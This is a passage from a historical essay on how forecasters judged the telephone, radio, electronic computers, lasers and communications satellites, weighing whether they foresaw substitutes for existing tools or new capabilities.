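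King understood the amplifier and the lines well, but forecast 50 million listeners in auditoriums. The forecast failed because radio could reach the same people at home, more cheaply and more comfortably. Book and Frontani also cite a test in which high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate a technology's success, which suggests that expertise alone is not enough to forecast well.

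Pool's method of collecting predictions and comparing them with events can identify successes and false alarms. It can't identify misses, the uses that nobody predicted, because there are no predictions of them to collect.

### Radio for places without wires

Marconi expected radio to carry messages where nobody could run a wire, above all between ships and the shore. According to Rosenberg, Marconi had steamship companies, newspapers and navies in mind as customers. They wanted to reach a particular person at a great distance, as they did by telegraph. The British word "wireless" reflects this thinking, since it names radio after the part of the telegraph it lacked.

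Being overheard was a defect for such customers, who expected a telegram they had paid for to reach one address. A radio transmitter sent the message to everyone in range with a suitable receiver, including a rival newspaper or an enemy navy. Field compares two-way radio to a party line, a telephone line shared by several households that could listen to each other's calls. But reaching everyone in range had some value even in Marconi's own market. Field notes that ships could all keep a receiver tuned to one frequency and hear any distress call.

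Marconi correctly predicted that radio would let ships beyond the horizon exchange messages with their owners. This was a new and important capability, although he described it as an extension of the telegraph. He missed a second new capability, speaking to a large audience at once, which was possible because anyone with a receiver could listen, a property his customers disliked.

The telephone engineer J. J. Carty made a similar forecast for speech. In 1891 he called telephony without wires an interesting possibility, limited in theory only by the curve of the earth. By 1915 AT&T was testing it over long distances, and Carty announced that its main function would be to reach places where nobody could string wires. He said it would act as "an extension of the wire system and a feeder to it". Rosenberg also uses the word "feeder" to describe what people in the 1830s thought railways would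 be to canals.

In 1930, when millions of people listened to broadcasts, Carty seemed to have missed the main use of radio telephony. His forecast looks more accurate after the spread of cellular telephones, which use radio to extend the telephone network, much as he said. Field dates AT&T's first mobile radiotelephones to 1946 and its first cellular system, in Chicago, to 1983, and by 1995 the United States had 25 million cellular subscribers. Most customers, however, bought a cellular telephone to use while moving about, not because wires couldn't reach them.

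Broadcasting grew out of amateur radio. In the autumn of 1916 de Forest began daily broadcasts from an experimental station in the Highbridge district of New York. His listeners were mostly amateurs with their own sets, along with radio operators on ships in the harbour. The Navy closed the amateur stations when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. In November 1920 Westinghouse's station KDKA went on the air in Pittsburgh, and by 1922 Americans were buying receivers in large numbers. By then the leading companies had agreed to share their patents, which let them sell vacuum tubes without suing one another.

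### Sarnoff's music box

David Sarnoff is usually credited with foreseeing radio broadcasting. He worked for the American Marconi company and later became president of its successor, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Sarnoff proposed a "Radio Music Box", a receiver with a loudspeaker that would sit on a parlour table and pick up music from a transmitter 25 to 50 miles away. He also suggested broadcasting lectures, baseball scores and announcements of national events, and thought farmers would be especially interested. If he wrote this in 1915, as he later said, he was far ahead of his industry.

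The date is doubtful. Hagley's *Who Was David Sarnoff?* still gives 1915. PBS's *About Sarnoff* gives November 1916 and adds that Edward Nally, the head of American Marconi, quickly rejected the idea. The surviving papers support neither account. Ben Haskins, in *Radio Music Box Memo*, summarises what Louise Benjamin, a historian of broadcasting, found in them:

- On 8 November 1916 Sarnoff sent Nally a short note about his "music box scheme". It mentions an earlier conversation but contains no details of the plan.
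- Nally answered the next day that "we should at once take steps to protect our interests", which is far from a rejection.
- In May 1925 a researcher who searched the files for Sarnoff could find nothing earlier than 1916.
- The detailed plan appears in a 28-page report that Sarnoff wrote on 31 January 1920.

Sarnoff told the Saturday Evening Post in 1926 that he had the 1915 memo in front of him, but nobody else seems to have seen it. The version in most histories comes from a 1938 book by Gleason Archer, who printed a text that RCA had supplied. According to United States Early Radio History, Archer never saw the original memo. Sarnoff most likely had the idea by November 1916 and worked it out by January 1920, though it's possible that he did write a memo in 1915 and it was lost.

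The later dates make Sarnoff's foresight less impressive. By November 1916 de Forest was already broadcasting every day in the city where Sarnoff worked, and a biographer who had known Sarnoff in those years thought this had prompted the note. Sarnoff's January 1920 plan still deserves credit as a forecast, because it came nine months before KDKA began broadcasting.

Sarnoff's sales forecast was also a good one. He supposed that one million of the country's 15 million families might buy a set at $75, for a total of $75 million. His estimate of the number of families was much too low. Florencia Pierri's short account of RCA's early receivers also calls his first thoughts about profits wildly low, but reports that RCA sold $83.5 million worth of radios within three years. That is only 11 percent more than Sarnoff's figure, though he gave no period for it and RCA had competitors. His main mistake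 was to count mostly on profits from receivers to pay for the programmes, because RCA later decided that it needed advertising.

Sarnoff, like Marconi, described radio by comparing it with existing tools, but he wanted to make it a household utility "in the same sense as the piano or phonograph". He knew about the telephone concerts, and wrote that attempts to bring music into the house by wire had failed because wires did not suit the purpose. Radio's lack of privacy was not a defect in a substitute for the phonograph, because nobody minds if the neighbours hear the same song. Thinking of radio as a substitute therefore helped him see its main use, which the comparison with the telegraph had obscured.

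### Comparing with a tool or with a worker

The telephone and radio are good evidence that people judge a new technology against an existing tool, but not that they judge it against a human role. Western Union, Gray, Marconi and Carty all thought about networks and messages. None of the forecasts described above depended on a telegraph clerk's wages, whereas the sales pitch for the phonograph depended on a stenographer's. These two cases therefore offer only an analogy to support the claim that AI forecasters think too much about jobs.

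Comparing an invention with an existing tool did not stop people from predicting new capabilities. Some of the bolder forecasts were right but early. Elon University quotes the journalist Kate Field, who predicted in 1878 that two people talking by telephone hundreds of miles apart would one day see each other. In 1912 the writer S. C. Gilfillan promised a "home theatre of 1930", in which millions of people would see and hear the same performance at once. The people who overlooked radio broadcasting were mostly selling private messages, so they may have compared radio with the telegraph as much because of their business as because of any limit on their imagination.

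William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, remarked in about 1878 that America needed the telephone more than Britain did, because Britain had a superabundance of messengers and errand boys. The remark comes from a later history of the telephone, so the wording may not be exact. If Preece did reason this way, he was judging demand for the telephone by the supply of errand boys, and he could not have estimated from that how many people would want to talk to someone in another town.

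## The electronic computer as a replacement for human computers, 1943 to 1956

The electronic computer took its name from the workers it replaced. According to Lavington's *Early British Computers* (1980), a computer before 1940 was a clerk who used a hand calculating machine to do standard sums for wages, insurance tables and astronomical predictions. People therefore judged the new machine against a human role, which they had not done with the telephone or the radio. Some leading experts concluded that a handful of machines would be enough for a whole country.

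### What human computers did

People worked as computers long before electronic computers existed. In 1792 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony divided up the work of making new logarithmic and trigonometric tables. According to the encyclopedia article *Calculation and Computation*, six eminent mathematicians chose the equations, ten more reduced them to simple arithmetic, and a hundred other people, some of them hairdressers, did the sums. By the twentieth century most human computers were low-paid women who worked for governments, insurance companies, scientists and engineers.

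In the Second World War, the United States Army needed human computers to calculate firing tables, which told gunners how to aim. The calculations had to allow for temperature, air density and wind drift (*Female Computers, Unsung Heroes of World War II*, Invention & Technology), and every combination of weapon and ammunition needed its own table (*Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps*, U.S. Army Ordnance, 1961). *Before the ENIAC* (Polachek, 1997) reports that at one point more than 100 female students were working on the tables, and that the backlog kept growing.

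To find a shell's path, a computer divided its flight into short steps of time. At the start of each step she knew the shell's height y, its horizontal speed x′ and its vertical speed y′. The historian Maarten Bullynck quotes instructions for what came next:

1. Look up the squares of the two speeds in a table and add them, which gives the square of the total speed.
2. Use that result to look up G, which measures air resistance at that speed, and use the height to look up H, which allows for the thinner air higher up.
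3. Calculate E = G × H ÷ C, where C is a constant for the shell, by adding and subtracting logarithms.
4. Multiply E by x′ and by y′, which gives the rate at which the air is slowing the shell in each direction.

She then allowed for gravity, worked out what the shell's speed and position would be a moment later, and repeated the process until the shell reached the ground. One trajectory required about 750 multiplications, and one firing table required at least 2,000 trajectories.

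### From 20 hours to 30 seconds

In 1943 the physicist John Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert, both at the University of Pennsylvania, persuaded the Army to pay for an electronic machine to do this work. It became ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, and began practical work in December 1945, too late for the war. According to History of Information, "and Computer" was added to the name because Mauchly stressed that the machine could handle more general problems, although "computer" was then the name of a human job.

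*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) is the usual source for comparisons of speed. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute a 60-second shell trajectory. The differential analyser, a mechanical calculating machine that the Army already had, needed 15 minutes, and ENIAC needed 30 seconds.

Weik, who worked for the Army laboratory that used ENIAC, doesn't explain where the 20 hours came from, but the figure is plausible. *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*, a description of a computer built by the British firm Ferranti, puts a human operator's output at about 500 multiplications of ten-digit numbers a day. At that rate, 750 multiplications would take 12 hours, leaving 8 of the 20 hours for additions, looking things up and copying. The columnist Edward Willett gives a higher figure of up to 40 hours per trajectory.

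Twenty hours is 72,000 seconds, so a machine that needs 30 seconds does the work of 2,400 people. The table repeats that division for the other figures, assuming an eight-hour working day.

| Task | Time for one person | Time for the machine | People one machine equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | 20 hours | Differential analyser: 15 minutes | 80 |
| One trajectory | 20 hours | ENIAC: 30 seconds | 2,400 |
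| One trajectory, slower estimate | 40 hours | ENIAC: 30 seconds | 4,800 |
| 500 ten-digit multiplications | 8 hours | Ferranti machine: 2 seconds | 14,400 |

These ratios overstate the machines' advantage because they leave out breakdowns and set-up time. Weik writes that setting up and checking a new problem on ENIAC at first took weeks. That mattered less for firing tables, where the machine repeated one kind of calculation thousands of times. A table of 2,000 trajectories would take 100 people ten weeks, at 40 hours a week each, and ENIAC less than 17 hours of running time.

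The New York Times reported that building ENIAC took more than 200,000 hours of labour, according to Communications of the ACM. The same labour would have produced about five firing tables by hand, so ENIAC could save as much labour as its construction took by computing firing tables alone.

### Why a handful of machines looked sufficient

Dividing the number of people who calculate for a living by the number each machine can replace seems to give the number of machines a country needs. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people in the United States calculated full time. If one ENIAC does the work of 2,400 of them, the country needs between four and five ENIACs. At the Ferranti ratio, it needs less than one machine.

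This assumes that people want the same amount of calculation however cheap it becomes. A better formula is N = W × g ÷ r, where N is the number of machines, W is the number of human computers, g is the factor by which demand for calculation grows once it is cheap, and r is the number of people one machine equals. In the pessimistic estimate, g is 1. If g is 100, the same country needs more than 400 machines.

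There was evidence at the time that g would be well above 1. The Army ran two differential analysers day and night during the war, each doing the work of about 80 people by Weik's figures, and still had a backlog. In the late 1940s, 600 scientists, from mathematicians to sociologists, brought their problems to a meeting at Harvard. Time's *600 men a machine* reported that many important lines of research had "bogged down in a morass of figures", and that scientists often gave up in despair. Their demand for calculation wouldn't have appeared in any count of human computers, because they had never hired any for the work they abandoned.

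The Army used ENIAC for weather prediction, atomic energy, cosmic ray research and wind tunnel design, and universities could use it free of charge, according to the National Museum of the United States Army. The Computer History Museum's *ENIAC* suggests that the machine may have run more calculations in its ten years than all of humanity had before it. If that is even roughly right, demand for calculation grew enormously before computers were common.

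Counting a machine as a number of people also hides its greater speed on calculations that must be done in sequence. A room of 2,400 human computers could match ENIAC's output over a month, but could not finish a single trajectory in 30 seconds, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The delay hardly matters for a firing table, but a weather forecast calculated from the equations of physics is useless if it is finished after the weather it predicts. Hiring more people would have helped only up to a point, so some of what looked like an old task done faster was a new capability.

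### Aiken, Hartree and Watson on demand

Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, an electromechanical computer unveiled in 1944, is often quoted as saying that the United States would need only a few computers. The number varies from two or three to ten. *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation* (Cohen, 1998) presents documentary evidence that Aiken did once say that one or two would suffice. But he was talking about a special kind of use, not all the computing the country might want, so the remark is poor evidence that he expected little demand.

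The chapter *Bessie* in Paul Ceruzzi's history *Reckoners* opens with a remark Aiken made in 1956. He said that if a machine designed to solve differential equations turned out to have the same basic logic as one designed to make bills for a department store, he would regard this as "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". In 1954, General Electric had already installed a UNIVAC, a general-purpose computer from ENIAC's designers, to calculate its payroll.

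Aiken had practical reasons for separating scientific and business machines. Ceruzzi explains that business equipment handled eight to ten digits, with two after the decimal point, while Aiken had asked for 23 digits because scientific quantities vary far more in size. Yet Aiken's 1937 proposal was to build a scientific calculator from the internal parts of standard business machines. He also did pioneering work on computer billing for electric and gas companies, according to Invention & Technology's *Father Of The Computer Age*. So he did foresee that computers would make bills, but he wrongly thought that billing needed a different kind of computer from science.

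In 1950 Douglas Hartree, a British physicist and expert on numerical calculation, estimated how many computers Britain needed. He said there was already one in Cambridge, one in Manchester and one at the National Physical Laboratory, and added, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all", as quoted in *Douglas Hartree*, a short biography on a website about early British business computers. If all three existing computers had been as fast as Ferranti's machine, they could have done the multiplications of more than 43,000 people, so Hartree may have thought his estimate was generous.

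Hartree was also used to thinking of computing as a shared national facility. *The ACE, the 'British National Computer'* describes how he helped create the laboratory's Mathematics Division, set up in 1945 after government scientists had called for a national centre to coordinate machine computing. Such a centre makes sense if a country needs only one or two machines.

But Hartree knew of unmet demand. According to an encyclopedia article also called *Douglas Hartree*, his inaugural lecture described economic, medical and sociological problems that nobody could study because of the "formidable load of computing involved". He told an interviewer that making one field of human activity a thousand times faster was "almost unimaginable", and compared it to travelling from London to Cambridge in five seconds. He seems to have foreseen new uses for calculation without expecting them to need many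 machines. He also helped the catering company J. Lyons to develop LEO, the first computer used for business.

Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. This is the most famous estimate but the weakest evidence, because historians dispute the quotation, according to TechRadar's *7 tech predictions that were way off the mark*. Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho open a 2004 study of computer forecasts with it but write only that Watson "was quoted as saying" it, according to the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*.

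Watson committed IBM's engineers to building the Mark I, but Ceruzzi writes that he did not see much future in making scientific computers and expected business data processing to remain IBM's main trade. He was right that business customers mattered most. But IBM's managers, like Aiken, thought of scientific and business machines as different things, and they treated the Mark I as a military project rather than a prototype for products.

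### Lovelace, Turing and Berkeley

More than a century before Aiken's remark, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace had explained why one machine could do both jobs. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could work on things other than numbers if someone could express the relations between them in suitable symbols. For example, if the rules of harmony could be put in that form, the engine might compose music of any complexity. Composing was already a human task, but her general claim covered far more than the arithmetic that human computers did, and she made it without a working machine.

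In 1936, the British mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols according to a table of rules. He showed that one such machine could imitate any other, given the other's rules as input. *Military Roots*, a chapter in a history of the computer industry, emphasises that this machine processed symbols, not only numbers. On Turing's account, whether a computer solves equations or prints bills depends on its instructions.

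Turing reached this result by analysing what a human computer does with pencil and paper. He asked what the steps of the job had in common and ignored what the job was for, so the comparison with a human role did not narrow his view.

He then worked on codebreaking, which, according to the same history, was the first purpose to justify large government spending on electronic computing machines. Because the work was secret, public discussion in the 1940s lacked the best example of machines that handled language. The public forecasts may have been narrow partly for that reason.

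In 1949 Edmund Berkeley published a much broader forecast in *Giant Brains*, the first book on electronic computers for a general audience. According to *We Have Never Been Digital* in Communications of the ACM, he discussed automatic translation, machines that take dictation or read print, lawnmowers that steer themselves, and a cooking machine controlled by program tapes. He also imagined a system in which "all the pages of all books will be available by machine".

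Nearly everything on this list replaces a worker, such as a translator, a typist, a gardener or a cook. Berkeley promoted the machines as doing the work of hundreds of people for the wages of a dozen. He thought in terms of substitution as much as anyone did, but he forecast several important uses decades early because he considered many jobs besides the human computer's. Only the library comes close to a new capability, and it resembles the book-sized library that Clarke said he would have believed possible in 1962.

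Businesses soon took up the idea. By the end of 1951, the LEO computer was doing office work for Lyons. B. V. Bowden's *Faster than Thought* (1953), a British book about computers, included a flow chart for deducting income tax from wages. That same year W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist at Hughes Aircraft, told his colleagues that the coming changes would resemble those brought by printing but be far greater. No American company had yet used a computer for administration. Those that later did were almost always disappointed, because the machines needed more staff and took longer to get working than expected.

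### Rosenberg's defence of the pessimists

Rosenberg defends the low estimates, arguing that Watson was not necessarily far wrong if a computer meant the kind of machine that existed just after the war. ENIAC filled a huge room and was bound to be unreliable because its 18,000 vacuum tubes all had to work at the same time. On this view, the pessimists judged the existing machine correctly but failed to foresee how small, cheap and reliable its successors would be.

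ENIAC cost $486,804 and weighed more than 30 tons. In its first years at the Army's proving ground, it had long breakdowns and ran only briefly without errors. Weik dates the end of the worst trouble to early 1949. Nobody could have sold such machines by the thousand, whatever uses they had thought of. The disappointment of companies that tried computers in the 1950s shows that even a good idea for using one could fail on the equipment then available.

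The defence doesn't work for estimates as low as one or four, because demand passed those numbers while computers still ran on vacuum tubes. In 1952 a team led by the mathematician John von Neumann finished a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. *Calculation and Computation* reports that seventeen other American research centres built similar machines, which is more than the highest figure usually attributed to Aiken for the whole country. Expectations also rose before the hardware became cheap. Schnaars and Carvalho found that experts underestimated computers only before 1950, and that the forecasts of the 1950s were wildly optimistic.

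Hardware explains even less of Aiken's remark about department stores. *Harvard pioneer of digital frontiers*, a Times Higher Education review of a book about him, says he realised that computers would inevitably become much smaller. But a smaller machine can still be specialised. In 1956 Aiken lacked confidence that one machine could do very different kinds of work, although Turing had made the argument for this twenty years earlier.

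Forecasters therefore underestimated the number of computers mostly because they did not foresee cheap hardware, which made the difference between a market of hundreds and one of millions. This explains much less of their error about what computers would be used for. Thinking of the machine as a replacement for human computers contributed to that second error, but probably less than the machine's name suggests. Human computers already calculated wages, so a forecaster who considered the whole job would have expected payroll to be a major use. Aiken and Hartree mostly had scientific calculation in mind because it was their own work.

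In the mid-1960s, computers were used mainly for office work, an old task that Aiken, Berkeley and Lyons had all named. Judged at that point, the forecasters who gave low estimates had underrated a substitute, as with the railways, rather than missed a new capability. By the 1990s, communication and entertainment mattered far more, which makes the pessimists' record worse. Hartree expected four computers in Britain and discussed the problems they would solve, but he did not suggest that people might use them to write to each other.

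## The laser and the communications satellite

Aiken and Hartree could compare the computer with people who did sums, but the laser's inventors had nothing to compare it with, because no worker or tool produced light of that kind. If forecasters can see only substitutes, they would have seen no use for it. The communications satellite is a more direct challenge to the claim that forecasters miss new capabilities, because Clarke described one in detail twenty years before the first commercial one went into orbit.

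### A light source with no obvious predecessor

In a lamp, atoms give off light independently, so the light spreads in every direction and mixes many wavelengths. In a laser, light passes through a material whose atoms have already absorbed energy and triggers them to release more light of the same wavelength, in the same direction and in step with the first. Mirrors send the light back and forth through the material, and it grows stronger with each pass.

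A laser produces a narrow beam of very regular waves. A lens can focus the beam onto a spot small and hot enough to cut metal. The beam also stays narrow over long distances, which helps in measuring them. Because the waves are as regular as a radio transmitter's, engineers can use them to carry a great deal of information.

Clarke's table lists the laser among the inventions that nobody expected, although the science was old. Rosenberg traces that science to a 1916 paper by Albert Einstein. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Bright Idea*, by the 1930s scientists had the theory and the optical techniques to build a laser, but nothing brought the two together until around 1950, when physicists were using leftover radar equipment to study how molecules respond to microwaves, which are short radio waves. Their work led to the maser, which amplifies microwaves, and the laser does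 the same for light.

Rosenberg's observation that the laser was not an obvious substitute for anything is true of customers, who owned nothing that a laser would replace. Its inventors, however, did have an existing tool in mind, the maser, and they called their invention an "optical maser".

### Why Bell's patent department said no

Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, wrote down his first ideas for an optical maser in September 1957 (Bromberg, *The Birth of the Laser*, 1988). He developed the idea with Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, where Townes was a consultant. Bell's patent department at first refused to patent it. According to Townes's 1968 account, which Rosenberg quotes, the department explained that "optical waves had never been of any importance to communications", so the invention had little bearing on Bell's business.

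The inventor was recalling, a decade later, a decision that went against him. The refusal can't have lasted a year, since Bell applied for the patent in the summer of 1958, nearly two years before anybody made a laser work. EE World's *Today in Engineering History the Laser Is Patented* gives the patent's title as "masers and maser communication system". The inventors may have stressed communication because the lawyers had asked what light had to do with telephones. By 1962 Bell was promoting the idea of using light for communication in a film, *The Conquest of Light*. An extract in Distillations' *The Man, the Myth, the Laser* introduces light as a relative of the radio waves that already carried telephone and television signals.

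Researchers had therefore named communication as a use by 1958. They also had measurement in mind, since Warren (2020) writes that Schawlow and Townes conceived the laser while researching microwave spectroscopy, which identifies molecules by the radiation they absorb. It is harder to say when anyone first thought of cutting with lasers. *Charles Townes Arthur Schawlow*, a short history from the American Physical Society, reports that researchers soon developed laser tools for surgery. But they had working beams by then, so this doesn't show that anyone predicted the use. By 1967 the forecasters Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener could name all three uses together.

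In Townes's account, the lawyers mentioned none of these uses. But their job was to decide what mattered to a telephone company, so their failure to mention surgery and measurement is no evidence of whether they could imagine such uses. They can fairly be blamed only for dismissing the laser's use in communication.

### Lasers and glass fibre

Even on communication, the lawyers had some reason for doubt. APS points out that clouds and rain block a laser beam, which would make a telephone service unreliable. The beam needed a protected path, which glass fibre eventually provided. But Rosenberg notes that the fibres of the early 1960s were too crude for telephone transmission, and that their first significant use was in medical diagnosis. He adds that an excellent book on the telecommunications industry, published as late as 1981, did not discuss fibre optics.

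The effect on telephone traffic was enormous once engineers had combined the two. Rosenberg gives these capacities:

| Cable | Conversations at once | Multiple of 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| Best transatlantic cable in 1966 | 138 | 1 |
| First transatlantic fibre cable, 1988 | 40,000 | 290 |
| Fibre cables of the early 1990s | Nearly 1.5 million | About 10,900 |

Rosenberg thought in 1996 that perhaps no use of the laser had been more profound than telephone transmission. That may have been the laser's main use by then, but it was not a new capability. A rich government could already buy a telephone call across the Atlantic in 1957, and in 1966 it could have bought 40,000 at once by laying 290 cables, at absurd expense. The patent department had failed to see a better substitute for its own company's cables, which is the opposite of the complaint that forecasters anticipate substitutes and miss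 new capabilities.

Many of the laser's other uses were also new ways of doing old tasks. Rosenberg mentions cutting cloth, printing manuscripts, removing tumours and cleaning graffiti off walls, all of which people could already do before 1960. Most of the laser's uses therefore replaced something, but the laser itself had no obvious predecessor, which probably made those substitutions harder to find. The inventor of a better saw knows to ask people who use saws, but Townes and Schawlow would have had to think of tailors and eye surgeons.

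Judged by the common questions, the inventors named the laser's main use, which the lawyers missed. But the inventors did not foresee the whole system, because it depended on a kind of glass that nobody could yet make.

### Clarke's relay stations

Clarke first suggested relaying television from orbit in *Peacetime Uses for V2*, a letter in the February 1945 issue of the British radio magazine Wireless World. He wanted to use rockets like the V2, which Germany was then firing at London, to carry instruments into the upper atmosphere, and later to put about a hundredweight of them into orbit. He closed with a more remote possibility, "perhaps half a century ahead", of three repeater stations that would supply television to the whole planet. According to Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications*, he forgot the letter until radio engineers in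 Sri Lanka reminded him in 1968.

Arthur C. Clarke made a detailed case for communications satellites in *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (October 1945). Long-distance radio was unreliable because it relied on bouncing signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Television signals did not bounce, so a transmitter covered an area only about a hundred miles across. A chain of relay towers over several thousand miles would cost millions and still could not cross an ocean.

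Clarke's solution was a very high relay that stayed in one place in the sky. A satellite takes longer to go round the earth the farther out it is, because its path is longer and it moves more slowly. The period grows with the radius of the orbit to the power of 3/2:

1. Just above the atmosphere, about 6,600 km from the earth's centre, one circuit takes 90 minutes.
2. A circuit of 24 hours is 16 times as long.
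3. The radius must therefore be 16^(2/3), or about 6.35, times as large, which gives 42,000 km.

A satellite at that distance above the equator orbits at the same rate as the earth turns, so it stays over the same spot. This is now called a geostationary orbit. One station there can cover almost half the globe, and Clarke proposed three, spaced 120 degrees apart, with one for Africa and Europe, one for China and Oceania, and one for the Americas. Radio or optical beams would link them, so Clarke had proposed using light for communication thirteen years before Bell applied for its laser patent.

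He also checked that the transmitter would not need too much power. In his formula, the signal strength at a distance of d metres is 6.85 × √P ÷ d, where P is the power in watts. A simple aerial in orbit would need 94 kilowatts to reach the American standard for FM radio. Reflectors that aimed the signal at the earth would cut this by a factor of about 80, to 1.2 kilowatts. By comparison, London's television station used about 3 kilowatts to cover a radius of less than fifty miles.

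Clarke described the satellite partly as a substitute, writing that it would cost a fraction of "the world networks replaced" and that long-distance relay chains were hardly worth building any more. But he also saw that it would carry television across oceans, which no government could have bought in 1945. Here, thinking about an existing tool helped him find a new capability because he started from what the tool could not do.

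Clarke writes in American Heritage that a satellite first relayed a broadcast in December 1958. Early Bird, the first commercial satellite in the orbit he had proposed, was launched on 6 April 1965. It had about 240 telephone circuits, while the best transatlantic cable a year later had 138.

Clarke was less accurate about what satellites would replace. Ground networks survived, and Rosenberg notes that fibre optics unexpectedly weakened the prospects of communications satellites in the 1980s. The laser, which Bell's lawyers had thought irrelevant to telephones, helped take telephone traffic away from satellites. Clarke had also expected atomic-powered rockets within twenty years, but nobody has used one to launch a satellite.

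Clarke kept forecasting after Early Bird, with mixed results. In an article from about 1970, he predicted flat-rate telephone calls, news on a screen at home, and remote work. All three arrived, though later than he expected and mostly over cables. He also concluded that large cities were doomed and that a cleverer breed of chimpanzee might end the shortage of servants.

### The RAND study of 1946

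Seven months after Clarke's second article, engineers at Project RAND produced a much longer study. RAND was a research group that the US Army Air Forces had set up at the Douglas Aircraft Company. The Navy had begun looking into satellites, and General Curtis LeMay gave RAND three weeks to match the Navy's work. The study, *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), described a satellite that would carry 500 pounds of instruments about 300 miles up, at a cost of roughly $150 million.

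A chapter on the satellite's value listed a wide range of uses. The military could use it to help steer missiles, see where bombs had landed and observe the weather over enemy territory. Scientists could use it to carry a telescope above the atmosphere, measure cosmic rays and study how living things behave without weight. It could also photograph cloud patterns for weather forecasters and relay radio messages, preferably from the 24-hour orbit. But according to the chapter, other uses, perhaps including some of the most important, "will certainly be overlooked because of the novelty of the undertaking".

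The table compares Clarke's October article and the RAND study with what satellites were doing by about 2000.

| Later use | Could a government buy it in 1945? | Who named it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone calls between continents | Yes, by unreliable radio | Clarke and RAND | Foreseen |
| Live television across an ocean | No | Clarke | Foreseen |
| Daily pictures of the world's clouds | No | RAND | Foreseen |
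| Photographs of secret military sites | Partly, by risking aircraft | RAND, in general terms | Low ranking |
| Finding one's position to within metres, anywhere | No | Neither | Miss |

RAND compared the satellite with an observation aircraft that an enemy could not shoot down, but it put most weight on observing bomb damage and weather. The historian R. Cargill Hall writes in *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* that by the early 1950s the people working on satellites at RAND agreed that the first priority was instead to watch and record activity on the ground. The Soviet Union was so secretive that American leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack. Surveillance had become more important because politics had changed, which RAND's engineers could hardly have predicted.

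Satellite navigation fits the complaint better, since it was a new capability that became very important and neither forecast named it. The Navy came closest when, according to Hall, its representatives suggested in May 1946 that a satellite could serve as a navigation platform for guiding missiles and pilotless aircraft. Still, the two forecasts together named two of the three new capabilities in the table, a much better record than one would expect from the complaint.

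The people who controlled the money were harder to convince. In March 1948 a group of scientists advising the Defense Department agreed that a satellite was feasible, but found that neither service had shown a use worth the cost. According to an editorial note printed with Hall's chapter, the Air Force was also unwilling to back a study that questioned the role of the manned bomber. If that is right, some officers resisted the satellite because they saw it as a substitute for the bomber, which they wanted to keep.

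### Crews in orbit

In his October article, Clarke assumed that people would live on the relay station, the satellite that would do the most work. He wrote that it could have living quarters, laboratories and everything else its crew needed for comfort, and that regular rockets would bring supplies and replacement staff. Yet he could imagine a satellite without a crew, because in the same article he expected automatic rockets to send scientific readings back from orbit before any person went there.

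Clarke probably included a crew because he started from the idea of a space station, which was older than the idea of a relay. He cited a 1928 book about space travel by Hermann Noordung. In 1929, according to NASA's *Early Space Station Activities*, the rocket pioneer Hermann Oberth published designs for orbiting stations with living quarters, which he thought could serve as anything from scientific observation sites to military installations. Clarke added radio equipment to a station of this kind.

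Clarke did not explain what the crew would do for the relay. Radio equipment in 1945 depended on vacuum tubes, which burned out, so he may have wanted people there to replace them. If so, a crew was a sensible precaution. But his February letter had proposed the same three stations without mentioning people.

In a third kind of error, alongside missing a new capability and ranking it too low, the forecaster foresees the capability but keeps a human role in it. Clarke correctly predicted that one machine could send live pictures across an ocean, but he expected people aboard to run it. The mistake matters because a crew needs air, food and a way home, which only a few governments could afford to provide. According to Lakdiva, Clarke's orbit held more than 500 active satellites in 2021, and none of them had anyone aboard.

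RAND's engineers mostly avoided this error because they had worked out the weights. They assumed an "uninhabited scientific laboratory", since 500 pounds and 20 cubic feet were too little to support a person for days. Astronomers would receive its pictures by television. The engineers admitted that many of them had hoped the analysis would favour a vehicle fit for people, and they gave the possibility a short chapter. Lipp, Salter and Wehner (1951), in *Utility of a Satellite Vehicle for Reconnaissance*, then worked out how a satellite could televise scenes on the ground to receiving stations, with no observer in orbit.

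Governments nevertheless went on planning crewed observation posts. In December 1963 the United States announced the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small military station, and later planned for its crew of two to operate a large reconnaissance camera. It cancelled the project in June 1969, before any crew had flown. By then automatic satellites had been sending back photographs for almost nine years. The Soviet Union put crews on military stations in the 1970s, but it too gave up the idea and relied on automatic satellites.

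People did work in orbit, running experiments and sometimes making repairs. In 1993 astronauts fixed the blurring in images from the Hubble Space Telescope, an automatic observatory of the kind RAND had proposed, and then left it to run without a crew.

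## Lists of forecasts scored against what happened

Clarke was right about relay stations but wrong about their crews, so a writer can make him look good or bad by choosing which forecast to cite. Scoring a whole list of forecasts prevents this selection, provided that the forecasters wrote the list before anyone knew the results. Several researchers have scored such lists, but they compared hit rates across fields of technology rather than between substitutes and new capabilities. Their results therefore test only indirectly whether forecasters anticipate substitutes and miss new capabilities.

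### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best-known list is in *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute. They listed a hundred technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", and said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list.

Elsewhere in the book, Kahn and Wiener denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, still reads their list of a hundred innovations as predictions because of a second list that follows it. The second list contains 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If all 25 were less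 likely than the original hundred, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83 percent.

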